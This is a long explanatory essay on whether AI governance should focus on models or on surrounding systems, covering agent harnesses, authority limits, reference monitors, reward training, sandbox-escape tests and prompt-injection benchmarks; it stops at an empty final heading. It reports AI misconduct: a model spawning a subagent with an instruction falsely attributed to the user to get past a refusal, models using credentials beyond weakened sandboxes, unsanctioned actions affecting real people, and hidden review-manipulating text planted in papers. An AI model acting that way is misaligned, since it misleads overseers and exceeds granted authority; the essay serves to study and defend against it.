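# Should AI governance focus on models or on the systems that surround them?

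## What is the difference between governing a model and governing the system around it?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company practices that determine how organisations build artificial intelligence and what they may do with it. A growing part of it concerns AI agents, which are programs that, as well as answering questions, carry out tasks by browsing websites, sending email, writing software or spending money. Model-level governance deals with how the model, the trained network that selects the agent's next action, is trained, tested and released. System-level governance deals with what surrounds the model: the software that runs it, the accounts it can reach, the record of who is responsible for it, and the computer it runs on. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the two with road safety. Governing the model is like training drivers,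 while governing the system is like installing traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect all drivers regardless of their training.

### What an agent is made of

Most general-purpose agents today run on a large language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Training first fits the weights to predict vast amounts of writing. Later rounds, known as alignment training, push the model towards following instructions and staying within acceptable conduct. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download, run and retrain.

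A model alone can only produce output. It becomes an agent when someone puts it inside a harness, the software that gives it standing instructions, memory and tools. A tool is any outside program the model can call on, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a bank's payment service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describe a loop of three steps: plan, act, observe the outcome, then round again. The model does the planning. The harness turns the model's output into actions and turns the results back into text for the model. (Reid and colleagues reserve the word "scaffold" for the software that supplies tools and memory; in looser usage "harness" covers that too.)

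An agent can stay the same while the model running it changes. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They ran on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and each had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In November, OpenAI began sending different tasks to different, cheaper models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A customer's Dot could thus keep the same mailbox and the same permission to spend while the model running it changed. A safety test of GPT-6 Astra would then cover only part of what that Dot does. One model can also run as thousands of separate instances, each with its own user, history and tools, and Chan and colleagues think these differences may justify treating the instances differently.

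Three parties matter: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts an agent to work; and the user, who gives it tasks day to day. For example, the developer may be an AI company, the deployer a firm, and the user the firm's bookkeeper. With a personal agent, the deployer and the user are usually the same person.

### One invoice, from instruction to payment

A small company might use an agent to read its email and pay its invoices. *The Future Is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026) introduced a version of Meta's Muse agent that works in the background for small businesses.

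The first decisions come long before the company signs up, and the company has no part in them. When the developer trains the model, a rule can specify what the training should achieve, such as that the model follows the company's instructions over a stranger's, or that it checks with someone before sending money to a new account. The next stage is testing. An evaluation suited to this job might give the model a mock mailbox, hide forged invoices among the real ones and count how many of the forgeries it tries to pay. A law could require such a test, or forbid release below a certain score.

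Next, an employee connects the mailbox and the bank account and sets what the agent's logins allow. The agent might be able to read mail but not delete it, and to pay from one account but not another. The employee also writes the standing instructions, perhaps half a page on which invoices to pay and whom to ask about the rest. If there were a registry of agents, the company would enter this one now, with the name of whoever is responsible for it. Somebody must also choose the computer the agent runs on and decide what else that computer can access.

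An invoice arrives by email. The harness combines the standing instructions, a description of the tools and the email into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns a few lines requesting a call to the payment tool with a specific payee, account number and sum. This request is only text, and no money moves until another piece of software acts on it.

A permission can take effect in that gap. A component between the model and the bank, called the enforcement point, can compare the account number with a list of approved suppliers and then allow the payment, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves it. Reid and colleagues also mention that a harness can provide approval checkpoints. A restriction like this, enforced by software outside the model, is an authority limit. If the request passes, the tool sends the order to the bank, which receives a valid login and applies any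 limits it has set for the customer. The confirmation returns to the model as more text, the harness logs the step, and the loop moves on to the next email.

Now suppose someone forged the email to trick the agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent will read, and the agent mistakes that text for an instruction. This can work because the model receives its real instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably distinguishes them.

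The planted line might state that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the new account today without asking anyone. Good training may lead the model to ignore it, and testing may have given some idea of how often it won't. Even if the model follows the instruction, the list of approved suppliers blocks the payment, provided the forger's account is not on the list and the agent cannot edit the list. A registry would not stop the payment, but the bank or the real supplier could use it afterward to find out whom to call.

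Containment means running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and keeping a way to shut it down. The sandbox can keep the agent away from the payroll files, and the shutdown mechanism lets the company stop it after a bad payment. Neither does much to prevent the first bad payment, because the agent's job is to make payments.

### Which measures belong to which level

Most of these measures can be sorted by whether they come with the model for everyone who deploys it, and whether they still help once the model has produced a bad request.

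| Measure | Usually in the hands of | Travels with the model? | Helps after a bad request? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Developer | Yes | No | Model |
| Evaluation before release | Developer or outside tester | Yes, through the decision to release | No | Model |
| Permissions and other authority limits | Deployer, or a service such as a bank | No | Yes | System |
| Registration | Deployer and the registry's keeper | No | Afterwards, by showing who answers for the agent | System |
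| Containment | Whoever runs the computer | No | Yes, within its boundary | System |
| Standing instructions | Developer, deployer or both | Only in part | No | Straddles the line |
| Filters from the developer | Developer | Only while the developer controls access | Yes, when they catch it | Straddles the line |

The last two rows don't fit neatly. Standing instructions sit in the harness, and a deployer can rewrite them in a minute, which makes them look like part of the system. But they work only as far as the model follows them. A model might not follow an instruction never to pay a new account without approval, whereas a list of approved suppliers blocks payments to any other account whatever the model decides. Chan and colleagues accordingly group prompting with retraining a model and filtering its training data.

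Filters also fall between the model and the system around it. They are separate programs, often smaller models, that scan the main model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Like authority limits, they work independently of the main model's own judgement. But the developer supplies them along with access to the model, and the company paying for that access may have no say over them. If the model is open-weight, the deployer can leave them out.

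The terms used in the literature can be misleading here. Chan and colleagues use "system-level" for interventions on the AI system itself, chiefly training and prompting, so their term covers much of what is model-level in the table. Their term "agent infrastructure" is closer to the table's system level. It refers to shared protocols and technical systems outside the agent, including ways to tie an agent to a legal person, oversee its actions and undo them.

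One company may also control both the model and the system around it. OpenAI develops the models behind Dots and offers the agents as a feature of ChatGPT. Meta runs Muse with a feature called Muse Secure VM, which is meant to protect users' data (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). The distinction still applies, because a regulator can ask such a company separately how it trained the model and what it lets the agent access. But "developer" and "deployer" are then roles, and one firm can be answerable in both.

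### Why agents sharpen the choice

When a chatbot gets something wrong, the immediate result is wrong text, and a person usually has to act on it before it has any consequence. An agent, however, acts through people's accounts. Parvez (2026) points out in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Muse and Dots can access emails, logins and calendar events. A service may be unable to distinguish an agent logged in as its user from the user, and Chan and colleagues observe that services requiring a login would attribute the agent's actions to that user by default. For the company with the invoices, the quality of the model largely determines how often a bad payment request comes up, while what the company has connected, and under what limits, determines how much a bad request can cost.

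Personal agents have spread fast. Meta made Muse available on September 8, 2026, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits because volumes were higher than either company had expected. Those limits were a control outside the model, held partly by another company, and they were loosened within days to meet commercial demand. Forlini reports that Dots, which at first required a $100-a-month plan, opened to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2 and became available in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

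Agents will also increasingly deal with one another. Osmonbekov writes that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how a consumer's agent communicates with a business's agent. Reid and colleagues warn that as agents cross from one organisation to another, deployers lose the ability to use the available controls. This is already partly true of the invoice agent, whose owner can restrict what it pays but can't control who writes to it or what software wrote the message.

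The tasks are getting longer too. The usual measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, often 50%. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

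The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon measured for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and models do worse where success takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with the figures OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as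 Google's.

An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, doesn't show what it can safely do alone, because failing half the time is too unreliable for unsupervised work. But as horizons lengthen, agents can do more work and take more separate actions between human checks.

People disagree about whether governance should focus mainly on the model or on the system around it. Those who favour the model argue that relatively few developers train the most capable models, that a flaw or fix in a model reaches every deployment, and that a capable enough agent may get around external limits. Those who favour the surrounding system reply that no one can yet train or test a model well enough to be sure of all its behaviour, and that external limits do not depend on the model behaving well. Chan and colleagues take a moderate form of the second view. They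 argue that changing an agent's behaviour directly is useful but does not settle how the many different agents will interact with each other and with everyone else. The underlying disagreement is about whether a model can be safe in itself or only in a particular setting.

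## Is safety a property of the model or of its setting?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attached file, as plenty of honest emails do. The harmful part is the file, which the attacker has no reason to show to the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

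Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Whether an output is harmful often depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model often lacks that information, and a person who means harm can withhold it.
3. Without the information, the model will refuse too many requests, or too few, or some of each.
4. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise real news stories for someone who then added the misleading part.

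### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, in which they include students cheating on homework as well as crime. They think the argument also applies, less strongly, to accidents and prompt injection, but they don't work through those cases. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and think it is important to train models to refuse requests for it.

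Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject consented. But many developers make their models refuse to generate any nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worth the loss of legitimate uses, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a rule built into the model can still be justified when the model lacks context, depending partly on how much a blanket refusal would hinder honest users.

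The second premise is weaker for many agents. It holds best when the attacker runs the model, because the attacker then decides what information the model gets. But the small company runs its own invoice agent and wants to give it information about suppliers and their deliveries, while the forger controls only one email. The model may have all the context it needs and still follow the wrong instructions.

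Someone else can also supply the context a model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying facts about the user, such as an institutional affiliation, and letting the model answer a risky question only if the user qualifies. Narayanan and Kapoor have since objected that a model would need extensive personal information to judge a user's intent, and that handing it over creates a new risk of leaks. This is a good objection to a model that reads everything about its user, but a much weaker one when the model receives a single verified fact, such as a job at a virology laboratory.

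In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe responded to the essay by arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer on where to intervene than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider alignment training useless and allow exceptions of their own. The two sides still disagree about how common the exceptions are. They may be rare when a user misuses a chatbot. But when an agent works for an honest owner, many of the likely failures are accidents and prompt injections, where Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think their argument is weaker.

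### What Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) takes a firmer line, arguing that the limits on training models to refuse misuse are inherent and unlikely to be fixable. It extends this conclusion to misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and again places the primary defence downstream of the model. It still credits alignment training with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers.

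The phishing argument can't support this extension, because a misaligned agent's failures don't come from a malicious user hiding context. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on claims about how organisations adopt technology and how capable AI will become. They expect that a system will have to succeed at less critical tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, so one that took commands too literally would fail early. They treat deception during those trials as an engineering problem. They also say that control is much more tractable if AI systems don't become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI.

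The phishing argument doesn't depend on any of this. The spread of personal agents is some evidence against the claim about gradual trust. Meta's Muse, which can spend its users' money, reached millions of people within weeks, and its payment limits soon went up. Shopping has much lower stakes than running a power station, so this doesn't refute the claim where the stakes are highest, but it suggests that commercial pressure can shorten the trial period.

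In their latest statement, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call restricting the release of models brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity of hospitals, power grids and other targets to withstand attacks and recover. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that resilience needs many parts of government to work together, which the United States has done badly. These arguments are not objections to alignment training, since a developer can train a model carefully whether or not anyone restricts its release.

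### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical devices have long judged safety in the setting where a product is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this tradition downstream safety. They use "upstream safety" for the newer work that examines what a general-purpose model can do, such as help someone make a bioweapon, before anyone has chosen an application for it.

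A downstream engineer starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, traces the failures that could cause it, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. The hazards depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force around frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomy before they start work. Engineers also have to consider the harm a system can do when it works exactly as intended.

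Some standards let a manufacturer assess a component apart from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric car motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so no assessment done in advance could cover them all.

The same tradition also gives a reason to examine the model itself. Engineers worry about common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. If a thousand companies run agents on one model, they all inherit its flaws. Each company could study its own setting carefully and still miss that the other 999 were about to make the same mistake.

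### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

A different argument for working outside the model comes from computer security and goes back to the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that some users would be malicious and concluded that designers had to build security in from the start. Hiring experts to attack the finished system could reveal flaws, but the panel wrote that failed attacks would not show that the system was secure.

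An opinion piece, The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, applies the study's central idea to AI. A reference monitor is the component that decides whether a program may carry out each action it requests. It must meet three conditions:

- It is tamperproof, so the programs it restrains cannot alter it.
- The system invokes it on every access, with no way round.
- It is small enough for people to verify completely.

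A large language model fails the first condition because a prompt injection can override the rules it is supposed to enforce. It fails the third because nobody can check billions of weights as they would a short program. The Next Web says it fails the second because it tends to misuse its authority when an outsider tricks it, but that is a different fault. A better reason is that an agent can write and launch a program that then accesses files without the model checking each one.

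The fault The Next Web describes is called the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy worked with a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the customers' billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

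In Hardy's view, the code that wrote the compiler's output contained no error. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file by name would not have solved the problem, because there were other sensitive files and there would be more. Hardy proposed replacing names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

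*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or agent and a resource they may access. The attack occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent accesses the target for the user. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to list everyone's salaries, and the agent lists them.

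Hardy's confused deputy, often cited as a reason to move control out of the model, involved a computer that already had control outside the compiler. The operating system checked the request to open the billing file and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The check was in the right place but had no information about who the compiler was acting for.

### From "not the enforcer" to "outside the model"

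The Next Web concludes that governance has to be built around a model because the model itself cannot enforce the rules. The claim about enforcement is sound. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, reaches the same view on enforcement, because untrusted data can override a rule in the prompt no matter how well the developer has trained the model.

The conclusion that governance belongs outside the model needs further premises. An outside check must be able to cover everything the agent does, its rules must be able to describe the harms that matter, and whatever the rules permit must be tolerable. A bank shouldn't rely on a cashier's honesty to keep the vault shut, but it still checks the cashier's references, because a dishonest cashier can do harm without opening the vault.

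In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what its governance covers. Anything the system can do that no rule covers is a risk, and McCann calls rules about things it cannot do "theater". Suppose an agent has tools for email, a database and web browsing, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent could look up private data, put it into a web address and open that address, which would send the data out without passing through the filter. Checking the emails for credit card numbers would be theater if the agent had no way to obtain any.

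McCann argues from Rice's theorem (1953) that adding more filters can never fully close the gap. The theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. Compliance with a policy is such a property, so nobody can build a filter that judges every program correctly. McCann proposes taking away the program's power to act directly. The program can only submit a structured request, and a gate checks whether the request carries the right permission. This check is simple, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

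This is only a limited argument against training. The theorem rules out a judge that is right about every program, but it sets no lower limit on how often a particular model will misbehave in a particular job. McCann accepts that several imperfect checks together can be safe enough for many uses. The solution also addresses a different and much easier question. The gate can establish that the agent has permission to make payments, rather than that a particular payment is a good idea. McCann acknowledges that a system with a bad policy will faithfully carry it out.

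*Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor around an agent, has the same limit. It treats the agent and its model as possibly hostile and guarantees that every effect goes through the monitor before reaching the outside world. This guarantee holds even if the monitor approves the wrong things.

### What only the model can do

The strongest case for working on the model begins with the gaps in outside rules. Nobody can list every harm in advance, and an agent can do harm through an action it is allowed to take. For example, a genuine supplier on the invoice company's approved list might bill for work it never did. The payment would go through because the account number matches the one on the list. To catch the false bill, something has to compare the invoice with the earlier emails about the job and notice that they don't agree.

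Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives an example that involves no suspicious action. In 2025 a researcher found hidden text in 18 scientific papers telling any AI that read them to give a positive review. It is unclear how well this worked, but an agent that obeyed would have done only what its user asked, which was to write a review. Rescorla, a security engineer, reports that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. He considers such limits at best a partial solution, because blocking harmful actions doesn't correct a manipulated judgement.

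The model also has to work out what the task is. Suppose the owner tells the invoice agent to pay what is due but to go easy on cash this month. A spending cap can limit the total, but the model has to judge which suppliers would be willing to wait and which would stop deliveries.

Adding more outside control doesn't easily solve this. If the owner tightens the limits until no permitted payment could do harm, the agent can no longer pay invoices. A second model that reviews the payments can use judgement, but *Ring-0 by Default* points out that it still receives text that the agent controls. The reviewer is also no easier to verify than the first model, and a checker small enough to verify completely will usually be too simple to judge difficult cases.

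The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group agrees that outside control matters while AI is close to human ability, but expects it to fail against systems far beyond that. It compares the problem to espionage. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. Ordinary security can assume that some parties are on the defender's side and that attackers will put only limited effort into any one target.

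How much weight this deserves depends partly on a forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and soon far surpass people, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither. But the point about insiders doesn't depend on the forecast, because access rules are weakest against someone with legitimate access, and an agent needs access to be useful.

Outside limits leave important work undone, but it doesn't follow that training can give a model the judgement to do that work reliably. Rescorla reports that nobody knows how to eliminate unpredictable behaviour in current models, even when no one is attacking them.

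### Using both

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues for layers of safeguards because every available measure fails when used alone. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, but has to find nearly all of it, and the model may still piece together the missing knowledge from harmless sources. Refusal training mostly suppresses an ability without removing it, so a determined attacker may bring it back. Attackers also find ways around filters on the finished system.

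Siddiqui and colleagues would also separate hard limits from alignment. Alignment depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. A hard limit, such as one on detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, would apply in every context. This proposal resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for content that is harmful no matter who has it, though it covers more. It suggests that some rules belong in the model even if the phishing argument is right.

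The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries to pay 1 in 100 forged invoices and an outside check misses 1 in 10 of those payments. If the failures are independent, 1 forgery in 1,000 gets through. If every forgery that fools the model also passes the check, 1 in 100 still gets through. A forger who knows about both layers will look for invoices that get past both. Two checks that run on the same model are especially likely to share a weakness, which is the common mode failure that McDermid and colleagues describe. A list of approved accounts can also fail, but for different reasons than a language model does.

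### Good behaviour and proof of authority

Much of the dispute comes from conflating two questions: whether an agent behaves well, and whether someone can show who authorised what it did. The Next Web separates them. Even if a model were perfectly aligned, an auditor couldn't learn from it who had used it, on which data and under whose policy, because those are facts about the deployment and the weights don't contain them. But the piece then defines governance as the second question, which places governance outside the model by definition and makes the argument from the reference monitor unnecessary. A government that wants to stop agents from helping to make weapons is also engaged in governance, and it is concerned with how they behave.

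An agent's performance and the controls around it can fail independently. An agent might pay every invoice correctly for a year even though nobody could say who had given it access to the account. An agent with a signed approval for every permission and a complete log might still pay a forger. In the salary example, the agent promptly and accurately does what the employee asked, and the fault is that the employee had no right to ask.

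Judging an agent's behaviour and showing its authority also require different evidence. To judge behaviour, a company needs tests and a record of how often the agent has gone wrong in similar work. To show authority, it needs a record, made before anything went wrong, of who granted each permission, to whom and for what purpose. After a bad payment, a bank deciding who should bear the loss will ask for the record of permissions, while the company deciding whether to switch the agent back on will want to know how likely another bad payment is.

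## How far can training keep an agent within its authority?

Training is how a developer makes a bad request less likely in the first place, before any outside check has to catch it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's alignment training aims to make the model's behaviour match the values in a written document, Claude's constitution. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards around it.)

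### From written principles to practice tasks

A developer starts by writing down how the model should behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one such principle from Claude's constitution, that the model should act the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Writing down a principle doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer has to turn the principles into training examples. In one common method, the model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. Training then makes responses like the rewritten one more likely.

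An agent also has to learn whose instructions to follow. Developers usually put their own rules first, then the deployer's standing instructions, then the user's requests. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email, gets no authority. The harness marks where each piece of text came from, and the training examples include conflicting instructions. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email that demands payment, and training rewards the model for summarising the email without paying. The model can still misjudge the marks, because it reads them in the same stream as all the other text.

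While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which this ranking worked and then failed. A subagent, a second instance doing part of the job, refused to do a code review because the order had not come directly from the user. Fable 5.1's reasoning included the line "a peer's message isn't consent", but it then started a new subagent with an opening instruction presented as coming from the human user. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and that it did so in service of the user's task rather than a separate goal.

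Feedback is the next ingredient. A reviewer might compare two runs of the invoice agent, one that asks before paying a new account and one that simply pays, and pick the first. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score, r. The standard formula for the probability that a reviewer prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

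People can't label every response, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, so developers use a reward model to score responses in their place. The difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted chance that a reviewer will prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance for the leader. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit reviewers' actual choices, then trains the main model to produce responses that score well.

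Agents also train on practice tasks, which a program often scores by checking the outcome. This scoring can reward agents for exceeding their authority. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If the agent's login has expired, stopping to report it earns nothing, so guessing a password scores better on average even if only one guess in fifty works. The developer can fix this by giving an honest report half a point. A guess that works 40% of the time then earns 0.4 on average, which is less than the agent would get for stopping. But an agent with a 40% chance of finishing a hard task by legitimate means would also score higher by giving up. The developer therefore needs a mix of broken and merely difficult tasks, and a grader that can tell them apart.

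### How often Claude models reach outside a weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5 had also taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

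Anthropic's test of this kind, Siren, gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something useful outside it, as O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The instructions can stress urgency or ask the agent to search, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside. A hardened outer sandbox protects real systems. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the test comes closer to measuring the model alone.

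Siren's headline figures are lower than the ones Pogorelec reported. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the same first and last figures. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable claim to authorisation. Its headline figures count only the last, which probably explains why they are lower. By both Siren's and Pogorelec's measures, the rate fell more than tenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

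The newest models still reached outside their limits, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so most of the progress is in what they do after finding a way out. That progress matters a great deal if the worry is theft or sabotage. It is less comforting to a company whose agent isn't allowed to open the payroll files, because an agent that opens them has exceeded its authority even if it does nothing further with them.

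杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully worked out why the models improved. Its researchers think that training examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped, along with factors they have yet to identify. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' conduct in the institute's tests. According to cheema, such awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2.

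### How often prompt injections succeed

Unlike Siren, prompt injection tests include an attacker who tries to trick the agent. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many different models. The attackers' aims include getting the agent to leak private data, destroy files and make unwanted payments.

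In September 2026, Anthropic published detailed results for attacks on Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Within fifteen tries, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports on OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, an older model than its current GPT-6.2 Astra. Those tests found few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. The second result is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email, because that email is outside content.

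These rates depend heavily on the attacks used. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that the model had a failure rate of 2.0% within fifteen tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. On the benchmark's September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the model's rate was 4.8%.

A fixed set of attacks also makes a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan therefore built an automated attacker, Shade, and trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then gave Shade 200 tries at each of the same scenarios against newer models. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. "Probes" are a separate safeguard that inspects incoming material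 for planted instructions.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt in the first test but failed at nine in ten in the stronger one, although the model and the scenarios were the same. Anthropic regards the stronger test as highly permissive, since few real attackers could practise on the exact job they meant to hijack. As a stress test, it is a poor forecast of how often customers' agents will fail. Still, the 2.68% from the first test evidently depended as much on the attacker's skill as on the model's resistance.

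The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the behavior of another model. In the stronger test, a filter against cyberattacks passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result is impressive, but it can't be generalized to all attacks because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. The filter was meant to stop people misusing the model, but it apparently made the product easier to hijack.

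The results are better for agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions, none succeeded in 110 scenarios. The Decoder similarly reported no successful attempts against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Fable 5.1's result with auto mode reflects both the model's training and the outside checks.

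### Where training goes wrong

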